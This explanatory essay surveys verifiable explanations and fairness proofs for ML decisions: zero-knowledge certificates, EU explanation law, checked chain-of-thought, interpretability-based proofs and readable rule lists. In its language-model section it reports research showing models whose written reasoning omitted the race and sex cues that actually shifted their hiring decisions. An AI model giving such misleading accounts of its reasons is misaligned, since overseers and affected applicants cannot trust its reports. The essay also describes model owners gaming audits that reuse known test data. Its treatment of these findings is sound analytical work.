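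The bank could instead prove a sufficient reason in zero knowledge. The seven-line proof of Ana's rule starts from a line about the model, so showing it to her would reveal something about the model. But checking such a proof is a quick calculation, and in theory a zero-knowledge proof can show that the check succeeds while keeping the data secret. Ana would then know that her rule is true of the committed model, which no proof about LIME could establish. For a large model, this might take too much computation, since the underlying proof can be enormous even without the cryptography.

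### A fairness certificate for each applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) has the bank give each applicant a decision, a number ε and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed both from the committed model. The number is meant to guarantee that everyone whose unprotected features lie within a distance ε of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their protected features are. This is individual fairness in the broader sense, applied to the people close to one applicant.

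Suppose a bank looks only at monthly income and sex, and approves women who earn at least 2,000 and men who earn at least 1,800. For an applicant who earns 2,500, the program calculates the distance from the cut-off once for each sex. The distance is 500 for a woman and 700 for a man. The smaller distance, 500, is the applicant's ε.

Cut-offs are harder to find in a neural network. Each on-off pattern of the hidden units corresponds to a region of possible inputs with flat boundaries, and within a region the scores are linear. There can be far too many regions to check them all, so the program searches outward from the applicant's region. It lists that region's boundaries with their distances from her input, crosses the nearest one, and adds the next region's boundaries to the list. It keeps taking the nearest boundary on the list until it reaches one where the decision changes.

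FairProof measures the distance to the endless flat surface that contains a wall, because finding the exact distance to the wall would require solving an optimisation problem, which would take a lot of computation to prove. If the applicant is at the point (0, 0) and a wall runs from (3, 4) to (3, 6), the wall is 5 away but the line through it is only 3 away. This can make ε too low but never too high, so the bank can't use it to make its model look fairer than it is. The proof must show that every region belongs to the committed network, that neighbouring regions differ in a single hidden unit, that the program always took the nearest wall, and that the scores of the two classes are equal at the last one. It reveals only the decision, ε and the number of walls the program examined.

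The program also has to confirm first that the applicant would get the same decision with every combination of protected features. At an income of 1,900, the bank in the example approves men and refuses women, so ε should be 0. But a man with this income is 100 above his cut-off and a woman is 100 below hers, so the smaller distance is still 100. The outline of the algorithm in *FairProof* doesn't list this check, although it would take only one more proved prediction per combination.

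This step would be useful by itself, because an applicant could learn whether the decision about her was biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense while the model stayed secret. The number ε is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how close she is to a cut-off. If a bank ignores sex and approves everyone who earns at least 2,000, somebody who earns 2,010 gets an ε of only 10, even though the bank hasn't discriminated against anyone.

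FairProof used networks with two hidden layers, whose sizes were four and two units, two and four, or eight and two. On the German credit data, with foreign-worker status as the protected feature, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to generate and 43.5 KB to store, and applicants could check it within seconds. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models, because the number of walls can become huge.

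*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) generates a proof of fairness in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. It derives bounds on fairness that the bank can compute from the model's weights, using quantities such as the most a layer can amplify a change in its input. The paper reports that these bounds are tighter than earlier ones, but a bound of this type can still be too loose to certify a fair model.

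### Why auditors need fresh data

Proofs of accuracy or group fairness need data about many people. Typically, an auditor supplies a test dataset, and the bank proves how its committed model performs on it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can earn a certificate on audit data its owner knew in advance and yet lack the certified property on fresh data from the same population. In one case, accuracy was above 99% on the audit data and below 30% on the fresh data.

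The cryptography works as intended in these cases. The proof shows that the committed model passed the test on that dataset, but the public cares about the people the model will judge later. Premise 3 fails because the specification states the wrong property.

Luck and colleagues propose a stronger definition of a secure certificate. A model should pass the audit if and only if it has the property being audited on the whole population the data come from, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate. This must hold for any model the owner might submit, however the owner produced it. They describe a general protocol and prove it meets the definition for any property, provided that the test data are independent of both the model and its training data.

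Ana's bank therefore has to commit to its model before it learns anything about the test data. If the auditor then draws 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random, the measured gap in approval rates will be within about 4.4 percentage points of the true gap in at least 95% of such audits. This calculation assumes that the sample didn't influence the model. If the bank has seen the sample and later submits a new model, that assumption may be false, and the auditor needs a new sample. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if the test data is public, or if it is reused after the owner has learned most of it, and that auditors need a continuous supply of fresh samples. For loans, fresh data could be slow to collect, since it may take years to find out who repays.

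They examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They rated FairProof, the individual-fairness scheme by Yadav and colleagues, as resilient. FairProof needs no audit dataset, because the bank issues a new certificate with every decision, based on that applicant's own data. For the same reason, its certificates can't show whether the bank approves men and women at similar rates.

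### What European law requires

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked how it had reached her score, the company said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting and claimed that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

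A court in Vienna then had to work out what the company must disclose. Its expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that the customer could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

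According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over only an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

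The counterfactual explanations described earlier fit this ruling well. They show Ana how different data would have changed the result, as in "With a guarantor and a steady income, we would have approved you." LIME's weights are harder to reconcile with the phrase "actually applied", since they belong to a formula that approximates the model. A zero-knowledge proof could address the Vienna court's concern about verification, because the customer could confirm that her explanation is true of the committed model without seeing anyone else's scores. The proof alone wouldn't satisfy the ruling, though, because nobody can read it as an explanation.

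Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws, such as Austria's, that generally deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority that receives the model can run a solver on it. If the bank has published a cryptographic commitment to its model, the authority can also check that it received that model. Weighing the interests is still a legal judgment, which cryptography can't replace.

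The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore matter most when a bank employee uses a score to make the final decision, because the data protection rules on automated decisions cover decisions made without human involvement. Article 86 doesn't require proof that the explanation is true.

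Ana probably can't use this right before 2 December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and in July 2026 EU legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these rules now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and ComplianceHub lists credit scoring among the uses affected. Even after that date, the Act will cover a private bank's system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly.

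## Language models: checked reasoning and proofs about internal mechanisms

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its application form with a letter, and a language model reads the letter and decides. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large number of examples to produce text. Sufficient reasons were easy to define for the form because, unlike a letter, it had a fixed list of features, each with a known set of values.

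### Why sufficient reasons don't fit free text

One could treat each word of the letter as a feature. Suppose Ana writes "I have a steady income", and the bank claims that the words "steady income" are enough for approval. The claim is true only if the model approves no matter what the other words are, even if the sentence becomes "I lost my steady income". Almost any word can matter like this, so a sufficient reason might have to include nearly the whole letter.

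Most replacements would also produce gibberish that no applicant would send. Feature constraints can exclude impossible applicants from a form, but nobody can write down constraints that separate sensible letters from nonsense. There are also far too many possible letters to search, since a 20-word letter has about 10⁹⁴ versions with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The networks in language models are much larger than those that verifiers can handle.

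Protected features are also harder to isolate in text. A tester can change an applicant's sex on a form without changing anything else, but in a letter or résumé, a name, pronoun or club membership can reveal it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names from résumés and added a college affiliation. Language models then favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, although the résumés did not state anyone's race.

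So some researchers instead check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, while others try to turn an account of the network's internal workings into a proof.

### Testing each step of an argument

Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. These steps look like an explanation of the answer, and a solver can check them if a program first translates them into logic. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this.

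In their example, a document says that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model answers in four steps:

| Step | Translation | Premise added | Source of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005 ∧ livesWith(Charlie, Bob) ∧ parent(Bob, Charlie) | The same statement | The question |
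| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Anyone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | For every x: if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then x qualifies | The same rule for anyone under 21 | The document |
| Charlie qualifies | qualifies(Charlie) | None | |

At each step, the solver tests whether the new formula contradicts or follows from what the program has already established. If it does neither, a language model proposes premises that might support the step. The program translates them, discards any that contradict the earlier statements, and runs the solver again. For example, the solver can't derive a limit on Charlie's age from his birth year alone, but with the added premise it can derive that he is at most 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows from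 the document because everyone who is 18 or younger is under 21.

If every step passes, the user gets the argument and all the premises it relies on. Otherwise, VeriCoT reports which step contradicts the others, lacks support or can't be translated. A second language model can check whether the premises are acceptable, since the solver would accept "the sky is purple" if nothing contradicted it.

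The result depends heavily on which premises the program finds. If the model had claimed that Charlie is at most 15, the solver would not have reported a contradiction, although Feng and colleagues write that it would. The premise gives only an upper limit, and somebody who is at most 15 is also at most 18. To find the contradiction, the program would need the further premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one. Without it, the false claim should still fail for lack of support, as long as no language model invents a premise that supports it.

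The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and questions about tax law. The figures for reasoning that failed follow from the others:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers if passed | Right answers if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
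| Tax law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing the check is strong evidence that a puzzle answer is right, but only weak evidence that a biomedical answer is. In both biomedicine and tax law, most of the correct answers came with reasoning that failed the check.

Feng and colleagues also showed the model the error reports and let it revise its reasoning. This seems to have improved the reasoning much more than the answers. The share of reasoning that passed rose to 60.1% for the puzzles, 33.4% for biomedicine and 25.2% for tax law, but the share of right answers changed by less than two percentage points in each case, and for the puzzles it fell.

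### Checking a chatbot against written rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a similar service called Automated Reasoning checks. It checks a chatbot's answers against a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules. Language models translate the document into logic once, and experts can correct the translation before anyone uses it. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver tests whether the answer follows from the policy.

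An, Bayless and colleagues illustrate the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* with a park that charges $37.50 for admission in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can also pay up to half of the final fee with credits, but doing so reduces their discount to 25%. Credits come in multiples of five and cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

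A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and the chatbot says that she doesn't have enough. Without credits, she would pay $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax, which is more than she has. With credits, the charge before tax is $28.125 + $10 = $38.125. She can cover $15 of this with credits that cost her $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. The $9 and the $23.125 come to $35.34 with tax, so she has enough. The solver finds both cases and reports that the chatbot's answer is true only under some assumptions. Two Claude models that judged the same answer without a solver accepted it.

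AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), shows how to set up a mortgage policy but describes no test supporting the figure.

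The company's own paper does describe a test. An and colleagues ran 563 cases three times each, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The service's reported "soundness" of 99.4% means that only 10 of its 1,689 decisions were wrongful approvals. A program that never approved anything would score 100%. The service classified 42.4% of cases correctly, which is the usual measure of accuracy. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

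An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a program for not approving answers, but argue that this suits regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than passing a question to a human agent. That is a reasonable way to run a chatbot, but a customer whose answer has been approved will care more about the one in 18. The test may also be unlike real use, because its wrong answers were made by mechanically altering correct ones. The data aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. According to AWS's documentation, the service only reports its findings, and the chatbot's operator decides what to do with them.

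### Translation is the weak step

When VeriCoT or the AWS service approves a bad argument, it is probably because a formula doesn't match the meaning of the original sentence or because a premise is false. Solver errors are rarely the cause.

AWS's experiments give some idea of how often this happens. When the service used a single translation of each answer, it wrongly approved 27 times. When it required three translations by language models to be logically equivalent, as tested by a solver, wrongful approvals fell to 10, but correct approvals also fell from 317 to 169. In the same test, two other systems, Logic-LM and LINC, failed to produce a usable translation in 68% and 41% of runs. A third, Proof of Thought, always produced one but approved 34% of the answers it should have rejected.

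In VeriCoT, the premises are a further source of error. Depending on the dataset, the language model used to evaluate them classified 4% to 13% of the premises attributed to the question or document as having no basis there. It also rejected 7% to 16% of the commonsense premises. The true rates could be higher or lower, since these are one model's classifications of another's output.

People can correct many of the mistakes. In one case study, An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the translation of an airline's refund policy. Before the corrections, 2 of the service's 13 approvals were wrong. Afterwards, all 20 of its approvals were right, and the share of correct answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test had only 62 cases, though, and people had used some of them while making the corrections.

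One mistake involved a general rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they weren't on it. The document lists exceptions elsewhere, including passengers who were denied boarding. The translation contained both rules but didn't say that one was an exception to the other, so it implied that these passengers were both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver found this contradiction and identified the two rules that caused it.

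A mistranslation that causes no contradiction is harder to find. Suppose the park's "older than 65" became "65 or older". A test with a 70-year-old would give the right result, and only one with a 65-year-old would reveal the mistake. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which trains a model to detect incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

Comparing several translations won't reveal a mistake they all share. Shared mistakes are most likely when the original text is ambiguous. For example, the airline's policy states that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but not whether this includes those who travelled anyway. Three language models could all produce translations based on the wrong reading. The resulting proof would be valid, but Premise 3, which requires the specification to state what people care about, would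 be false.

### Models that prove their answers

Translation matters less if the question is already formal. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues proposed the same year. These models demonstrate to a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. The verifier is a checker that people write for a particular kind of question.

For example, suppose a model has to find the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. It answers 6 and supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

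−1 · 84 + 3 · 30 = 6.

Because 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no larger number can divide both. The checker needs only a few simple calculations, and nobody has to trust the model. But someone has to write a checker for each kind of question, and no one can write one that determines whether an applicant will repay.

General-purpose checkers, such as the proof assistants Lean and Coq, already exist for mathematics and software. Nagashima (2026) reports in *ProofStudio* that OpenAI has released a large collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean versions, and that Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to produce machine-checked proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source software libraries can't crash, given certain assumptions. But a person still has to judge whether a formal statement captures what was intended.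 Nagashima cites recent work that found discrepancies between AI-generated arguments in prose and their formal versions.

Even when the formal statement is exactly right, the proof is about the answer, not the model. A Lean proof of a theorem is equally valid whether the model worked it out, remembered it or found it after a thousand failed attempts. Likewise, the numbers −1 and 3 prove that 6 is correct but don't show how the model got that answer. A sufficient reason, by contrast, is a statement about the model, and it can be true even if the model's decision is wrong.

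### A good argument for a decision made on other grounds

This difference matters for fairness, because a model can give a good argument for a decision that depended on something else. Karvonen and Marks tested this by having language models decide which candidates to interview. They changed only the names on real résumés from information technology workers, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white candidate, or from a man or a woman. All the models had instructions not to discriminate.

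When given short, simple instructions about the job, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences always favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

Some of the models had to explain their reasoning before they decided. Karvonen and Marks searched these explanations for keywords and had another language model review them. In the conditions where the decisions were biased, they found no explanation that mentioned race or sex.

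They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, because earlier work suggested that such models' written reasoning might be more faithful. Its interview rate was 10% to 11% higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but again the reasoning never mentioned either. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, some of the 63 changes could be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain the overall difference in interview rates.

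Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. A model that needs intermediate steps to solve a hard problem may have to write down what it actually uses. Judging a résumé doesn't require such steps, and plausible grounds for either decision are easy to find.

A check like VeriCoT's wouldn't have exposed the bias. Suppose a model writes that the job requires experience with cloud software, that the candidate has none, and that he therefore shouldn't get an interview. If the job description and the résumé support these premises, the argument passes, even if the model invited a woman with an identical résumé. To find the bias, one has to change the name and run the model again, the same test that revealed biased decisions about Ana's loan. With free text, however, one can run this test only on examples, so it can't prove that no biased decision exists.

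Still, a proof that an answer is right can sometimes be enough. Suppose Ana's bank has a written policy that determines the decision in every case, and a checker lets through only the decisions that follow from it. A hidden preference in the language model then can't change any decision that gets through. For those decisions to be fair, the policy must be fair and someone must establish the facts fairly. If a language model reads the letters and decides who has a "steady income", it could be stricter with women than with men, and the checker would receive only the result. An instruction to interview the top 10% of candidates doesn't determine who they are, so there is no right answer to prove.

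Looking inside a network can provide better evidence of what influenced its decision. As a network reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, and treated the differences as the network's representations of race and sex. They then adjusted the activations during each decision to set each representation to a neutral value halfway between the two groups.

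In four open models with 12 to 27 billion weights, this usually reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Because changing these numbers changed the decisions, they probably helped cause the bias that the written reasoning left out. But this evidence comes from a sample of résumés, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for other résumés.

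### Using an account of a network to prove its accuracy

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such accounts to prove how accurate a network must be. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers had about 8,300 weights each, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

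A transformer uses attention to give each part of the input a share of the weight, then combines the parts in those proportions. In these networks, larger numbers get much more attention. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4 relative to the others. If the input is 10, 20, 23 and 25, the 25 gets about 92% of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attends to, so it outputs 25.

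The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is would be to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. The shorter proofs use what the researchers learned about the network to cover many inputs at once:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
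| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

These are averages over the 151 networks. The accuracy in the last two rows is a guaranteed minimum, and the real accuracy is 99.9% in every case.

The proof in the middle row relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the network is right for every input made up of only the largest number, the last number (where the network gives its answer) and one other value, it is also right for inputs that mix several other values. For the input 10, 20, 23 and 25, one can check simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 10, 25 and 20, 20, 20, 25. This leaves roughly 64³, or 260,000, combinations to check. The proof also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, which saves more work but lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

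The shortest proof uses the whole account of the network. Since attention depends mainly on the size of a number, the proof groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the input contains whichever of them would do the most harm. If the network might fail in that case, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, including inputs the network gets right. It can therefore guarantee an accuracy of only 70.2%.

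The guarantee would have been just 34.9% without one trick. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, both add to the right answer's lead, and both depend on the same number y. If y is small, A adds 10 and B adds an average of 0. If y is large, A adds 0 and B adds an average of 10. Other factors can move B up to 1 away from its average. The lead is always at least 9, but taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 from A and −1 from B, a total of −1. This is too pessimistic because y can't be small and large at once. The trick is to add B's average for each value of y to A before looking for the worst case. The combined part is then always 10 and the rest of B is at least −1, so the guaranteed lead is 9.

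Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of their proofs. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful account of it led to a stronger guarantee. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, which is nearly true. Among proofs of the same type, networks that fitted this assumption more closely generally had stronger guarantees.

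The proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. A good explanation should lead to a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's real accuracy. This ties proof to explanation more closely than Lean does, since a false account of the network would give a weak guarantee or none. The proof has to be short to reflect understanding, because running the network on every input would prove its exact accuracy without explaining how it works.

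### Unexplained errors and the size of the models

Any description of the main pattern in a network's weights leaves out many small numbers that look like noise. A proof must assume that these add up in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each either +1 or −1. If they are random, their total will typically be about 10 in either direction, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for 100.

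The problem gets worse when errors pass from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues simplified three sets of weights separately, each with a small error. The worst-case error of the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. One solution they suggest is to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

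Real language models have many more layers in which errors can accumulate. The largest models that Karvonen and Marks adjusted have about three million times as many weights as these transformers, which also lack some standard components of language models. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). *Neural Interactive Proofs* says that a related approach based on mechanistic interpretability gives stronger guarantees than its own, but doesn't yet scale to the problems and models that paper studies.

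In principle, the same kind of proof could establish fairness. One could score a network on whether its decision stays the same when the applicant's name changes, instead of on whether it finds the largest number. The proof would then give a minimum for the share of letters that the model treats fairly. But the proof needs an exact description of the inputs, the D in D, M ⊨ P. Gross and colleagues could treat every combination of four numbers between 0 and 63 as equally likely. Nobody has a comparable description of the letters that people might write to a bank.

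## What checkable explanations cost in accuracy

If Ana's bank keeps its model and computes sufficient reasons for the model's decisions, the decisions and their accuracy stay the same, but computing the reasons takes time. The bank could instead replace the model with one that people can read, or train a new model so that its explanations are short or easy to prove. Either choice changes some decisions, and the new ones may be worse.

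### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate than an opaque one. Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. She writes that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than short lists of rules on such data when it is well prepared.

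She also thinks that tests on a fixed dataset miss how people build models in practice. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, and their most accurate models were simple.

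Complicated models also give people more chances to enter something wrong. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record, compared with 3% for a model that needs three entries.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. This is true of explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but the argument is weaker against the explanations discussed here. Ana's rule is exactly true of the model without describing all of it. A bank can therefore have faithful explanations and keep its opaque model, if computing them is practical. The explanations that readable models provide aren't always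 good either, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite the needlessly long paths in decision trees as an objection to Rudin's advice.

### A short rule list that matches COMPAS

The best-known evidence for Rudin's view comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Rudin is one of the authors. Their program, CORELS, learned to predict arrests within two years from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It produced this list:

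1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ · number of rules.

With λ = 0.005, as here, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least half a percent of the cases. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but the program can eliminate many at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of the cases, for a total of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of the cases, its total will be at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, whatever rules come later. The program can therefore skip every list that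 begins with those two rules.

When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data. Angelino and colleagues call this a certificate of optimality. With it, a bank whose readable model does badly can tell whether the program failed to find a good list or there wasn't one. But the certificate seems to consist of the completed search, so someone who doesn't trust the program would have to run another search.

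Angelino and colleagues split the data in ten ways and tested each list on people left out when building it. In seven of the ten cases, CORELS found the rules above, though not always in that order. In the other three, it added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high risk score counts as predicting an arrest. Random forests, boosted trees and several other methods were about as accurate, with no statistically significant differences.

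In this case, readability seems not to have reduced accuracy. But all these models were wrong about a third of the time, and Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that data from the justice system don't yet support highly accurate predictions. If the data contain few usable patterns, a simple model will be as accurate as a complicated one. We can therefore learn little from this case about problems where the data contain complicated patterns.

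### A readable rule that uses sex

The first rule treats men and women differently. The list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a woman of the same age and record. Both predictions are biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, and a reader can see this without a solver. Yet Rudin describes such a list as "involving only age and number of past crimes", although a table in the same paper mentions gender as an optional feature. This sort of mistake is easy to catch in a readable model, but somebody still has to read the rule and object to it.

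It is less clear how to fix the rule. Removing "is a man" would make the list treat men and women equally. But CORELS presumably included that condition because it reduced errors, so the new rule would probably flag more young women who wouldn't have been arrested again. If the whole rule were deleted, the list would miss some young men who would have been arrested again. Someone has to choose between these mistakes, and the readable model only lets people see the choice.

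The list doesn't include race, which CORELS left out even when it was available. Even so, both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrests much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6. Outsiders could only guess at such an explanation for COMPAS, but they can see that the list uses almost nothing except age and past offences, and can argue about whether it should use them.

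### When a readable form loses accuracy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defends a stronger version of Rudin's view, that interpretable models haven't proven less accurate in practice or in experiments on fixed datasets. But whether an interpretable model loses accuracy depends on the pattern it has to express.

An additive model calculates a score by adding up a separate effect for each feature. Ana's bank can use one without losing accuracy, because the points system described earlier makes the same decisions as the bank's original rule.

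No additive model can reproduce every decision of the bank that lends only to men with a guarantor and women without one. Such a model gives everyone b points, adds m for men and g for people with a guarantor, and approves anyone whose score is above a pass mark. The two groups that should be approved score b + m + g and b, and the two that should be refused score b + m and b + g. Both pairs add up to 2b + m + g, so the first two scores can't both be above the pass mark while the other two are below it. If the four groups are equally large, an additive model can match at most 75% of the bank's decisions. A decision tree that splits on sex and then on guarantor matches all of them and is just as easy to read.

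*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models do worse when the data are dominated by interactions among several features, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. It also reports that extending decision trees with additional techniques makes them less interpretable but greatly improves their performance, and that boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data. A bank that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model should therefore compare that model with boosted trees, because comparing it only with a neural network may make the loss look too small.

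Anyone who wants a readable model also has to choose which kind. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the best methods were usually explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. A dataset's characteristics helped predict how the methods would rank. Methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

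Rudin's comparisons also predate tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables and then applied to new ones. A rule list that matched the best opaque model in 2018 might not match the best one now. I expect little change for data like COMPAS, where every method did about equally well, but a bank with richer data can't assume the same.

### Training a network to give its own reasons

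A short rule list is rarely an option for images and text. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead train a network to output both its prediction and the part of the input that is supposed to be sufficient for that prediction.

During training, each input goes through the network twice. The first time, the network makes a prediction and selects some pixels or words. The program then keeps the selected ones, changes the rest and runs the network again. Training minimises

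prediction error + λ · change in the prediction + ξ · size of the selection.

The second term penalises selections that aren't sufficient, and the third penalises long ones. Without the third, the network could select the whole input, which is always sufficient.

For images, the program changes the unselected pixels with an attack that looks for a different prediction, moving each pixel by up to 0.12. For text, one version replaces the unselected words with a blank marker. The results were:

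| Task | Change in accuracy | Share of input selected | Selections that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | +0.15% | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | −1.96% | 13.0% | 90.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | −4.7% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews | −0.89% | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.32% | 39.0% | 95.9% |

Accuracy fell most on ImageNet, the hardest of the image tasks. Bassan and colleagues say that giving less weight to the two extra terms would preserve accuracy but could make the explanations worse. Training takes at least twice the usual computation. The trained network generates an explanation for an ImageNet prediction in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the three other methods they tested took two to four and a half minutes.

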